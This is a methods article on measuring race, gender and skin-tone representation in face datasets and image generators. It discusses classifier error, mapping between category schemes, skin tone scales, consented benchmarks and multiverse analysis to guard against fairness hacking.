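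Comparing several conditions can narrow the bounds further. *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) derives such a bound for a classifier that never applies a group's label to people outside the group. Suppose a classifier never labels men as women and labels 80 percent of the faces generated for "nurse" female. Its recall for women must be at least 0.80, because it would be exactly 0.80 if all the nurses were women and higher if some were men. If it labels 30 percent of all faces female, the true share of women is between 30 and 37.5 percent. The upper bound holds only if recall is the same for nurses as for everyone else, which an auditor shouldn't assume for DeepFace.

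Bounds on the difference in how a system treats two groups are often wide. In a lending example, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) found quite wide ranges when it used location and income as proxies for race. A wide range is still useful because it shows that the auditor needs better labels before drawing a conclusion.

### Correct totals can hide wrong labels

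Correcting a group's total doesn't correct the labels of individual faces. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes a confusion matrix as a set of flows between groups. A group's count stays right on average if the classifier wrongly adds as many people to it as it wrongly leaves out. But the group then contains some of the wrong people, which matters for a performance audit.

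Suppose a face verification system is right for 95 percent of men and 85 percent of women. An auditor's gender classifier mislabels 10 percent of each, and the test has equal numbers of both. The labeled groups are still the right size. But the group labeled male is 10 percent women, so its accuracy is 94 percent, and the group labeled female scores 86 percent. The measured gap is 8 points instead of 10. If the verification system is also less accurate on the faces that the gender classifier mislabels, the measured gap could be further from the true gap in either direction.

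Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured this effect with names instead of faces. They inferred race for 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race to the state. Among these voters, 20.4 percent of White people and 73.3 percent of Black people were registered Democrats. Grouping voters by each tool's most likely label understated this gap by 36 to 65 percent.

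They got much closer with a method called BIRDiE, which estimates race and party together. Using probabilities based on surnames and addresses, BIRDiE came within 3 points of the true gap of about 53. It assumes that a person's name is unrelated to their party once race and location are known. The equivalent assumption for a vision audit would be that a face's appearance doesn't affect the tested system's accuracy within a racial group, which is hard to defend when the system's input is the face.

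Missing labels create an error that one confusion matrix can't fix. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a usable race label for only about half of the voters in the four main groups. The Black voters for whom it answered "Unknown" averaged 55 years old, compared with 50 for all Black voters. Using only the model's labels, Pipal and colleagues overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years. Most of that error came from leaving out the voters without usable labels. Reweighting the remaining voters by race doesn't help, because the missing Black voters were older than the other Black voters.

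Wrong labels can directly harm people when software uses them. Ghosh and colleagues measured the error patterns of five programs: DeepFace and four that infer race or gender from names. The programs often labeled people from minority groups as White. Ghosh and colleagues then gave inferred labels to a LinkedIn algorithm that reorders a ranked list so that each group appears in proportion near the top.

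In a list of 3,251 chess players, one name-based program labeled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. The ranking algorithm counted the mislabeled men toward the Hispanic share, and actual Hispanic men were less well represented than in the original ranking. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels for fair ranking unless they are extremely accurate. More error is acceptable in an audit, because a researcher can correct a total without ranking individuals.

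### When two classifiers agree

Agreement between two classifiers is strong evidence that their labels are correct only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each is wrong about the gender of 10 percent of faces. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82 percent of faces and are right about almost 99 percent of those. If they instead share most of their mistakes, and both are wrong about the same 8 percent of faces, they agree on 96 percent but are right about only 92 percent of those. An auditor who looked only at agreement would prefer the second pair, even though the labels it agrees on are less reliable.

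Tools built in very different ways can fail on the same cases. Pipal and colleagues looked at 3,877 names that pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter records, had labeled incorrectly. Three language models were right about only 11 to 21 percent of the ones they labeled, compared with 88 to 98 percent for names that pyethnicity got right. Some names don't indicate a person's race, and neither do some faces, so a third or fourth classifier may add little.

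Dominguez-Catena and colleagues describe FairFace and DeepFace as independent but acknowledge that they may share biases. They very likely do for race, because DeepFace's race model appears to have been trained on FairFace's images. The two classifiers' agreement that White is the largest group is therefore little more evidence than one classifier's result. Shared training is less of a concern for gender, but DeepFace's known errors inflate the male share, so its finding of a male majority adds little to FairFace's. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend checking the results against human labels, which would provide better evidence than another classifier with similar training.

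### Compare two conditions with one classifier

An auditor often wants to know how two sets of images differ, such as a generator's pictures of nurses and engineers. Using the same classifier for both removes part of its error. If its recalls are the same in both sets, the formula for the observed share gives

$$q_1 - q_2 = (r_m + r_f - 1)(m_1 - m_2).$$

The rate of women labeled male cancels out. The remaining errors make a real difference look smaller, but they can't create or reverse a difference as long as the recalls add up to more than 1. With recalls of 0.98 and 0.80, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.8 points.

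For this reason, the difference between the multilingual and English parts of LAION-5B is more dependable than the male shares themselves. Both classifiers found a larger male majority in the multilingual part, and FairFace's range of 57 to 61 percent suggests a difference of about 4 points. For classifier error alone to produce that difference, FairFace's recall for women would have to be about 9 points lower in the multilingual part. That's possible, since the people shown there were somewhat older, but it is a much more specific problem than overall inaccuracy.

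The formula also weakens Teo and colleagues' criticism of earlier papers that reported making generators fairer by between 0.3 and 2.4 percent. Teo and colleagues argue that these improvements are doubtful because they found measurement errors of about 5 percent even with their best gender classifier for StyleGAN2. But if a paper used the same classifier before and after the change, and its recalls stayed the same, the error would have made the measured improvement smaller rather than created a false one. The greater concern is that sampling error or a slight change in the recalls could produce such small gains.

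The same classifier can have different recalls on different datasets. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) describes training one classifier on two face datasets and using it for both, to hold its bias constant. That removes differences between classifiers, but the faces in one dataset may still be harder to classify.

Doh and colleagues found that, on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFace correctly labeled 68.7 percent of "happy" women but only 11.3 percent of "unhappy" women. It labeled nearly all men correctly in both cases. At these rates, if a generator produced equal numbers of men and women for each emotion, DeepFace would label about 65 percent of the happy faces and 94 percent of the unhappy faces as men. An auditor could conclude that the generator associates unhappiness with men, even though the whole difference came from classifier error.

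Wei and colleagues found that image generators drew more men for negative emotions. They used FairFace to label gender and checked it separately for each emotion on about 4,000 generated faces. Its recall was at least 97% for both genders on every emotion, so its errors could shift the male share by at most 3 points. Doh and colleagues measured lower FairFace recall for some women drawn with negative traits, down to about 89%, so small shifts could still come from classifier error, but large ones are probably real.

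Their evidence is weaker for race. FairFace rarely confused White and Asian faces under any emotion, but it may still have confused White faces with faces in the merged group Others. Suppose its recall for White faces were 10 points higher for one emotion than for another. If 80 percent of the people a generator drew for each emotion were White, that difference alone would make the White share appear 8 points higher for the first. An auditor comparing race across these prompts would need to correct the counts for each emotion with that emotion's confusion matrix.

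## Decide whether shared categories are the right tool

Mapping categories and correcting counts are worth the effort only if race or gender labels can help answer the auditor's question. Sometimes another kind of label is more useful. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a camera app fails on dark skin can label skin tone and avoid matching race categories. But the alternatives measure different things from race, and most still require the auditor to choose categories.

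### Skin tone scales

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known audit to use skin tone, tested three commercial gender classifiers on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist assigned each person one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. Types I to III counted as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

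"Gender Shades" grouped faces by skin tone instead of race because skin tone varies widely within a racial category and racial categories change between countries and over time. For instance, a test set of light-skinned Black people can't show how software handles darker skin. Skin tone is also linked to a possible cause of errors, since default camera settings suit lighter skin and can expose darker skin badly.

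The Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to sunlight. Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites evidence that people with darker skin in particular find the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than other scales. Many newer audits use the ten-tone Monk Skin Tone scale.

Vision-language models can now apply the Monk scale better than untrained people. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) tested three models and 60 people on photographs with known skin tones.

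| Labeler | Average error, in tones | Exact tone | Correct as light, medium or dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 35% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 27% | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 19% | 71% |
| 60 people | 1.46 | 26% | 59% |

The photographs show only 19 people, and GPT-4o mini gave no usable answer for about a quarter of them. The human labelers were volunteers who scanned a QR code at a Munich university, so trained annotators might do better. But exact tones are hard to agree on even with detailed instructions. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) gave annotators a ten-page protocol, and pairs of them still chose the same tone only 38.8 percent of the time, though they came within one tone 88 percent of the time. Lighting is a large part of the problem, since a person with tone 10 can look like tone 3 under a strong light.

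Researchers often count a skin-tone label as correct if it is within one step of the true label, but this inflates the scores of models that favor the middle of the scale. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) scored models this way on the Fitzpatrick scale. Qwen labeled 98 percent of type IV faces as type III and scored 100 percent on type IV, because the two types are one step apart. It also labeled 95 percent of type V faces as type III, which is two steps away, and scored 5 percent on type V. Gemini scored between 78 and 97 percent on every type. An auditor should check a model's accuracy for each skin tone before using the model.

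Merging skin tones causes the same problem as merging races. Maurya and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label portraits from image generators and counted tones 1 to 5 as light. By that rule, 55 percent of the portraits that GPT-5 Image Mini drew from their less restrictive low-income prompts were light. The mean and variance they report imply that this share would fall to about 16 percent if only tones 1 to 4 counted as light, assuming the portraits' tones ranged from 4 to 7. Their main result doesn't depend on the boundary, because this generator's high-income portraits were 1.6 tones lighter on average than its low-income ones.

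A scale from light to dark also leaves out hue. *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023) measured both hue and lightness and found that face verification and image cropping were biased by both. Classifiers also tended to predict that people with redder skin were smiling.

### Why skin tone can't stand in for race

Some audits use skin tone in place of race. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (2025) does this, but calls skin tone an imperfect proxy. People of different races can have the same skin tone, as Kärkkäinen and Joo found for East Asian and White faces.

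People with the same race label can also have very different skin tones. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) labeled the race of 45,000 generated portraits and measured skin lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Faces labeled Black had an average lightness of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo's portraits, 48.0 in Flux Schnell's and 50.1 in Imagen 4 Fast's.

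Most faces with a lightness below 40 had the label Black, but using 40 as a cutoff for that label would have missed at least 132 of the 172 Imagen faces labeled Black. Only 40 Imagen faces of any race were below the cutoff. A soft mapping from race to skin tone wouldn't help either, because proportions measured on one generator would be badly wrong for another.

Skin tone labels assigned by people aren't fully independent of race. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) cites studies in which annotators' labels varied with their own region or culture and with the race they inferred for the person they were labeling. Measuring pixel colors avoids this, but shadows and lighting affect the result.

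### Group images without naming the groups

Clustering lets an auditor compare sets of images without giving any image a race label. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) generated one set of portraits from prompts that named ethnicities and genders, and another from prompts that named occupations. They converted the images to embeddings, divided the first set into clusters of similar images, and assigned each occupation portrait to the nearest cluster. They then described each cluster by the ethnicity and gender words in the prompts that produced its images. All three generators they tested underrepresented marginalized identities, to different extents.

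Clustering image embeddings works well for comparing occupations or generators if every image goes through the same embedding model and the same clusters. It can't show whether a generator matches a census, because no census counts people by cluster. Clusters can also reflect clothing or background, and the auditor chooses the number of clusters.

Interpreting a cluster can reintroduce the mapping problem. If 45 percent of a cluster's reference images came from prompts for Latino people and 35 percent from prompts for White people, calling it "the Latino cluster" repeats the mistake of matching categories that only partly overlap. The reference images also reflect the generator's stereotypes of each group.

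### Ask the people in the photographs

Self-reported labels remove the guesswork about how people identify. The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in 2025, has 10,318 images of 1,981 people who consented to the use of their images. Participants reported their own ancestry, pronouns, age and nationality, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). They also reported both their natural skin tone and how it looked in the photograph, so an auditor can separate skin tone from the effect of lighting. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025), which introduced FHIBE, compares it with 27 earlier datasets, only four of which mention consent.

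FHIBE has no race field, so comparing it with a race classifier still requires mapping ancestry to race. Participants had to choose at least one of five ancestral regions: Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. An Egyptian and a Nigerian could both choose Africa, while an Iraqi and a Japanese person could both choose Asia, so FairFace's Middle Eastern category is split between Africa and Asia. Narrower regions such as Western Asia would help separate these groups, but they were optional. A Black American could choose Africa, the Americas or both.

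FHIBE is suited to auditing the performance of face detection, face verification and similar systems. Sony aimed for an even spread over 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, which would put only about 40 people in each, so results for a single combination will be imprecise. Recruitment excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, and required some English. An auditor can't use FHIBE to find out who appears in another collection, and the dataset's terms forbid using it to train an ordinary race classifier.

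### Put the proxy in the prompt

Mucher and colleagues compare image generators with the US population using prompts that are statistically related to race but don't mention it. They borrowed the idea from American discrimination cases, in which courts accept evidence based on names and neighborhoods. Their prompts, such as "A person from Baltimore", named 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames. They generated 100 portraits for each prompt with each of three generators. The census provided a separate reference distribution for every prompt.

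The method still uses race labels. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each portrait White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other. On a sample of 300 portraits, its average kappa with two human labelers was 0.715, compared with 0.786 between the humans. For the Hispanic/Latino label alone, agreement among all three was only 0.463, and Gemini used that label more often than either human.

The average total variation distance from the census was 0.310 for Flux, 0.312 for Imagen and 0.452 for Stable Diffusion. Sampling error can't explain distances this large, since a generator that matched a typical US distribution would score only about 0.06 with 100 portraits per prompt. All three generators drew too few people labeled Black. The generators came closest to the census on surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

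A separate reference for each prompt can reveal errors that cancel out in a total, such as too many Asian CEOs and too few Asian nail technicians. But it still compares perceived labels with self-reported ones. Mucher and colleagues also don't treat the census as the right target. About 5 percent of US lawyers are Black, and a school might reasonably want a generator to show a higher share.

The race scores also did not capture a difference in skin tone. Flux and Imagen were almost equally far from the census, but Imagen's portraits showed lighter skin with less variation in tone. An auditor who has the images can also measure skin tone with little extra work.

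### Equal treatment can depend on the groups

A system can treat every group equally under one set of categories and unequally under another. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) proves this for software that sharpens blurry pictures. One such program, PULSE, turned a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man.

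Let $x^*$ be the original face, $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction and $c_i$ a group. One natural standard, which they call representation demographic parity, requires

$$P(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid x^* \in c_i)$$

to be the same for every group. Merging groups can break this equality, just as it can widen a classifier's accuracy gap. Once an auditor merges South Asian and East Asian, faces that the software moved from one to the other no longer count as errors, so the rate for Asian faces rises while the rate for White faces stays the same. The software can meet the standard both before and after the merger only if it never confuses the two Asian groups. Meeting it for every possible grouping would take perfect reconstruction.

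Proportional representation instead requires each group's share of the reconstructions to match its share of the originals. Jalal and colleagues show that software can meet even a stricter version for every grouping at once. Conditional proportional representation requires the shares to match for each blurry picture $y$:

$$P(\hat{x} \in c_i \mid y) = P(x^* \in c_i \mid y).$$

The software can choose at random among the faces that could have produced the blurry picture, in proportion to their probability. If the original face has a 70 percent chance of being White, a 20 percent chance of being East Asian and a 10 percent chance of being South Asian, the reconstructions follow the same proportions. Merging the two Asian groups gives 30 percent for both the original and the reconstructions.

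This standard disadvantages minorities because the method makes equal numbers of errors in each direction between two groups. With 80 White and 20 Asian faces, five errors each way would affect about 6 percent of the White people and 25 percent of the Asian people. When one group is a majority and the software can't always distinguish it from the others, no method can achieve both equal error rates and matching shares.

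The proofs concern reconstruction, not audits of labels. Even so, an auditor who reports equal accuracy across groups should name the groups and, where possible, check accuracy under a second grouping.

### Should auditors use race categories at all?

Doh, Höltgen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the categorization of race in machine learning is a flawed premise. They say the usual categories come from the United States, make little sense in Europe and erase mixed-race people. In their lay summary, they recommend replacing race categories with the traits that drive discrimination in each setting, such as skin tone, facial features, language or nationality, and having affected communities help choose them.

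The mismatches between category schemes support much of this criticism. But auditors who replace race with traits still have to draw boundaries, as the light and dark groups show, and they can miss what they are looking for. For example, a skin tone audit may not detect that a generator never draws an East Asian engineer.

Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, also reject the idea that race is a fixed, natural attribute, but they want researchers to keep measuring it because it affects how people are treated. They match different dimensions of race to different research questions. For example, self-identification suits studies of voting and attitudes, while the race that others perceive suits studies of discrimination. They ask researchers to justify the dimension and categories they choose, and to collect more than one measure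 if they can.

They welcome skin tone groups in computer vision but warn against equating physical traits with race. When software fails on dark skin, skin tone may describe the failure better than race does, because the software responds to pixels. But a person looking at an image generator's portraits of criminals sees race, so an audit of those portraits needs labels for perceived race.

Benthall and Haynes (2019), in *Racial categories in machine learning*, propose a way to find disadvantaged groups without using official race categories. They argue that using racial categories reinforces them, but that ignoring race leaves inequality unmeasured. Their method would use data on the appearance, class and national origin of the people in each neighborhood to find the combination of traits that differs most between neighborhoods, then divide people into groups by that combination. It could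 also use social networks instead of neighborhoods.

Hanna and colleagues are "hesitant to adopt" this solution. They object that race exists as a social fact whether or not an algorithm finds it, that housing segregation may be a poor guide to race in courts or schools, and that people will interpret the new groups as races. Benthall and Haynes hadn't implemented or tested the method. It also requires data on where people live or whom they know, so it can't be used on generated portraits or most photo collections.

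For image audits, Hanna and colleagues have the stronger case. Perceived race is imprecise, but no other label directly measures which races viewers see.

### What EU law allows

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that categorize individuals from biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation or certain other traits. The ban doesn't cover labeling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets.

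The exception therefore probably covers an auditor who labels a lawfully acquired photo collection to count racial groups, but it would not cover a shop that uses cameras to infer each customer's race. Gender isn't on the list of banned inferences. Even when the exception applies, data protection law still covers photographs of real people.

### Match the label to the question

| Audit question | Kind of label | Main limit |
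|---|---|---|
| Which races will viewers see in these images? | Perceived race, with written definitions | Doesn't show how people identify |
| Does a system work worse on darker skin? | Skin tone, checked separately for each tone | Misses differences between races with similar skin |
| Does a system work worse for people who identify with a group? | Self-reported ancestry, race or gender | Exists for few datasets and no generated people |
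| Do two prompts or generators produce different-looking people? | Clusters from one shared set of images | Can't be compared with a census |
| Does a generator reflect the people in a job or place? | Perceived race, with a reference for each prompt | The population may not be the right target |
| Do two old audits agree, when only their counts survive? | A common scheme for their race or gender labels | Can't recover categories that either audit merged |
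| Does a system disadvantage people who live apart from others? | Groups inferred from segregation | Untested, and needs data on where people live |

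## Run several mappings and report the results

An auditor who uses race categories still has to choose a mapping, and that choice can change the score greatly. In the invented audit of 1,000 generated faces, classifier A's total variation distance (TVD) is 0.02 with two groups, White and non-White, and a target of half for each. If the auditor instead merges Middle Eastern and Latino with White and sets a target of a quarter for each of the four resulting groups, the TVD is 0.49. A company could publish the first score and a critic the second, both using the same labels.

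An auditor can guard against this by choosing a main mapping before seeing the results, rerunning the audit under the other reasonable mappings, and publishing every score.

### Fairness hacking

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes two ways to pick an analysis for its result. In intra-metric fairness hacking, researchers keep one fairness measure and add or remove attributes, such as age or race, until they get the result they want. In inter-metric fairness hacking, they keep the attribute and try different measures. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one is statistically significant. Unlike p-hackers, fairness hackers may want either a significant or a nonsignificant result, depending on whether they aim to attack a system or defend it.

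They demonstrated both forms on a US medical survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes, using a model that predicted patients' use of health care. For race, 4 of 12 measures pointed to bias against White people and 8 to bias against Black people. The gap in equal opportunity, one of these measures, was 12.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.3 to 23.8. Correcting for the 134 attributes a hacker could have tried widened the interval to between −9.3 and 33.4, so the gap could have been due to chance.

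That correction deals with sampling error. It wouldn't help a reader choose between 0.02 and 0.49, because those scores use different categories and targets. The reader needs to see the results the other mappings would have given.

### One model, 28 evaluations

Researchers can compare results across mappings with multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. They list the decisions in an analysis and the reasonable options for each, then run every combination. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) adapted the method to algorithmic fairness. They used US census survey data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance, and combined the options for nine design decisions to get 61,440 versions of the model.

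They measured fairness with the equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap between racial groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. Zero means the groups have equal rates, and 1 is the worst possible score.

They then scored each model in 28 ways, without changing its predictions, by combining three decisions:

- compare White people with everyone else, or compare all nine racial groups separately
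- keep every group in the test data, or remove those already removed from the training data
- test on everyone, or on one of six narrower populations, such as Los Angeles residents or US citizens

For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with typical variation scored 0.638 in a comparison of all groups across the whole test set, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation. Comparing White people with everyone else often hid unequal treatment of particular minorities.

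Some of this spread is probably noise from small groups, the smallest of which made up about 0.01 percent of the training data. Los Angeles and San Francisco also have different populations, and a model may really work differently in each. The 94.5 percent figure therefore overstates how much arbitrary choices matter. Even so, one model can get both a poor score and a perfect one.

Simson and colleagues recommend testing a fixed model under several evaluations as a version of the method that needs little computation. A representation audit needs even less, because the auditor can apply each new mapping to the saved labels without running a classifier again.

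### Newer work on census tables and text

A changed result is weak evidence that the mapping matters unless the auditor knows how much results vary when the mapping stays the same. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) hid some people's race and sex labels in census data and checked whether an audit still recommended the same method for making a model fairer. The recommendation changed in 37.3 percent of comparisons. It changed in 53.8 percent when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also drew different rows of data. Without the second figure, a reader would have attributed the changes to the missing labels.

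The same check works for images. If an auditor generated a second set of 1,000 faces, classifier A's White share would typically change by about 2 percentage points. If a new mapping shifts a score by 0.02, that is no more than a rerun might shift it, but a shift of 0.20 clearly comes from the mapping.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a paper on text annotation, warns that even well-intentioned researchers can reach false conclusions through their choice of model, prompt or rule for mapping a model's answers to labels. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed a study of German politicians' language in 960 ways. Most results pointed in the same direction as the original, but some language models left more than half of the sentences unlabeled, and these failures were more common for some parties than for others. Unclear gender labels can likewise distort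 an image audit if they are more common in some groups than in others.

None of these studies used images. The closest evidence from images is Wei and colleagues' comparison of FairFace and DeepFace, in which the size of FairFace's lead depended on whether they used four or five race categories.

### Fix the main mapping first

Before computing any bias score, the auditor should write down the main mapping, the measure, the reference distribution and the list of alternatives, ideally in a public, dated registration. The auditor can reasonably use validation images to choose categories that the classifier labels accurately. *Embedding Arithmetic*, for example, dropped two race categories after examining FairFace's confusion matrix on a separate benchmark. Choosing categories for the bias score they produce, however, is fairness hacking.

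An auditor who combines two published audits can't follow this order, because they have already seen the results. They should then call the analysis exploratory and include every alternative mapping that has a serious argument behind it. If someone later finds a mistake in the main mapping, the auditor should publish both the original and the corrected result.

Published audits can supply alternative mappings. Studies of image generators that start from FairFace's labels treat Latino and Middle Eastern faces in at least three ways. Wei and colleagues put them in Others with Indian faces, *Embedding Arithmetic* left them out, and *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) used a classifier that merges them with White. The last paper also used classifiers with the labels White, Black, Asian and Indian, and treated these as matching the first classifier's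 four groups, so "White" was matched to a group that included Latino and Middle Eastern people.

### The 1,000 faces under every mapping

The grid below applies these choices to the invented audit. Each cell gives the TVD for classifier A, then for classifier B. The first reference assigns equal shares to the seven labels on A's list, and the second assigns equal shares to the six on B's. In both, when categories merge, their shares are added together. The third reference is Wei and colleagues' estimate of world population.

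| Common scheme | Sevenths | Sixths | World population | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate groups (main mapping) | 0.377, 0.397 | 0.353, 0.387 | No figure | B |
| Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern as Other | 0.377, 0.397 | 0.353, 0.387 | 0.41, 0.43 | B |
| White and non-White | 0.377, 0.397 | 0.353, 0.373 | 0.41, 0.43 | B |
| Middle Eastern merged with White | 0.374, 0.334 | 0.327, 0.300 | No figure | A |
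| Middle Eastern and Latino merged with White | 0.311, 0.261 | 0.240, 0.203 | No figure | A |
| Middle Eastern and Latino dropped | 0.467, 0.435 | 0.417, 0.385 | No figure | A |

Four cells are empty because the published population figures combine Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people. An auditor should leave such cells visible so readers don't assume the missing results agreed with the rest.

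White, or the merged group containing it, is the largest group in every filled cell and exceeds its target by at least 19 percentage points. Black faces fall short of their target in every scheme with a separate Black category. These findings don't depend on the mapping, although A's narrow White majority in the White and non-White scheme could be sampling error.

The size of the imbalance is much less certain, with scores from 0.24 to 0.47 for A and from 0.20 to 0.44 for B. Which classifier shows more bias depends on the scheme. B scores higher in 8 of the 14 filled cells, but this count doesn't show that B is more biased, because adding another scheme that merges Middle Eastern with White would change it.

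The pattern in the last column is more useful. B scores higher in every mapping that keeps Middle Eastern faces separate from White ones, and A scores higher in every mapping that merges the two or drops the Middle Eastern faces. A labeled 140 faces Middle Eastern, while B labeled only 80. The auditor should therefore have people look at the faces that only one classifier labeled Middle Eastern, which would do more to settle the ranking than running a dozen more mappings.

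### Too many mappings can hide a real finding

A large grid of analyses can make a solid result look fragile. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that five decisions with two options each produce 32 analyses. If one option is better justified in every decision, only one of the 32 analyses, or about 3 percent, uses the better option throughout. With three options per decision, the share falls to 0.4 percent. The average or range of all the results then mostly reflects less justified analyses.

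They suggest sorting decisions into three kinds. In some, the options are equivalent, such as sevenths and sixths here, since neither label list is a better basis for defining equal representation. In others, one option is clearly worse than an alternative, such as resetting the White target to one half just because the auditor merged everyone else. Adding a column of such reset targets to the grid would widen A's range from 0.24–0.47 to 0.02–0.49, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the audit had found nothing. For the remaining decisions, nobody knows which option is better. One of these is whether viewers would see the Latino faces as White, which the auditor can investigate by asking some viewers.

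Del Giudice and Gangestad also warn against mixing different questions in one analysis. Equal shares and world population are different standards, so averaging across the columns would make no sense. The last row describes only the faces that remain after dropping two groups, and the report should say so wherever it gives that row's scores.

Researchers don't always agree on which options to exclude. Linde and colleagues recount a dispute over a political science study with 3.6 billion combinations. Katrin Auspurg criticized the study for burying valid models among badly specified ones. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answered that what counts as justified is contested. For example, researchers could reasonably test the same theory on all OECD countries, the European Union or Western Europe.

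Excluding weak analyses can change the conclusion. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) reexamined three well-known multiverse analyses and kept only the models that fit a stated account of cause and effect. One result still looked fragile. The instability in another came from models that no such account supported, and the third no longer looked fragile. These were social science regressions, but an image auditor could also change the conclusion by excluding mappings. The auditor should therefore decide which mappings to exclude before seeing their scores, and publish the excluded ones with reasons. Linde and colleagues recommend registering a small set of important combinations in advance and having independent experts review it.

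### What current audits leave out

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) surveys research from 2022 to 2025 on bias in image generators. It found that most authors didn't defend their targets, whether equal shares or real-world statistics. Many measured the distance from a target without saying how much deviation would be acceptable, and few allowed for uncertainty or labeling errors. As a result, readers can't easily compare papers, and authors can claim to have achieved fairness after any reduction in a gap.

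The survey recorded each paper's models, prompts, attributes and measures, but not how it mapped race categories. We therefore do not know how often audits publish their mappings.

Smith and colleagues want authors to set a pass mark in advance if they claim that a system is fair. An auditor who uses several mappings must also decide what happens if the cells disagree. Under a limit of 0.25, the invented collection would pass in only one of the 14 filled cells, the one that merges Middle Eastern and Latino with White and uses sixths. A developer who could choose the mapping after seeing the results would choose that one, so it is sensible to require a pass under every mapping on the registered list.

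### What to publish

| Item | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Original labels before mapping, with each classifier's version, crop and prompt | Apply a different mapping |
| A mapping table with a row for every original label | See which categories the auditor merged or dropped |
| Numbers dropped, unclear or sent to Other, for each classifier and set of images | Check whether exclusions explain a difference |
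| A cross-tabulation of the classifiers' labels on the same faces | Find where they disagree, and how uncertain the difference between their scores is |
| The reference distribution for each scheme, with its source and the reason for using it | Recalculate the scores against another target |
| Error rates by group, measured on similar images | Correct the counts for classifier error |
| The score under every mapping, including any that failed | See which findings depend on the mapping |

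Readers need the individual scores as well as the range. *IPMAN* (2026) argues that the usual graphs of multiverse results make individual analyses hard to interpret. A grid of 18 cells fits in a table, and a larger one can go in a data file. For photographs of real people, the auditor can protect privacy by publishing the counts for each combination of original labels instead of a label for every image. Readers can still use these counts to try another mapping.

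If the auditor leaves out small groups, the report should give the cutoff. New York City's rules for audits of automated hiring tools, as Tomar describes them, require a count of people whose category is unknown but allow auditors to exclude categories below 2 percent of the data. In a set of 1,000 faces, that could remove a group of 19 people. A performance audit should also identify the group with the worst result and report how often a different group ranks worst in reruns.

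Mucher and colleagues already publish much of this for their audit of three image generators. They give the exact labeling prompt, explain that Native American and Pacific Islander people were counted as Other, and report how well the labelers agreed on each category. When labelers disagreed over the Hispanic/Latino label, the other label was White 59 percent of the time and Asian 33 percent of the time. Since White was the most common alternative, the first alternative mapping to run is one that merges Hispanic/Latino with White in both the image counts and the census shares, to see whether the three generators keep the same order.
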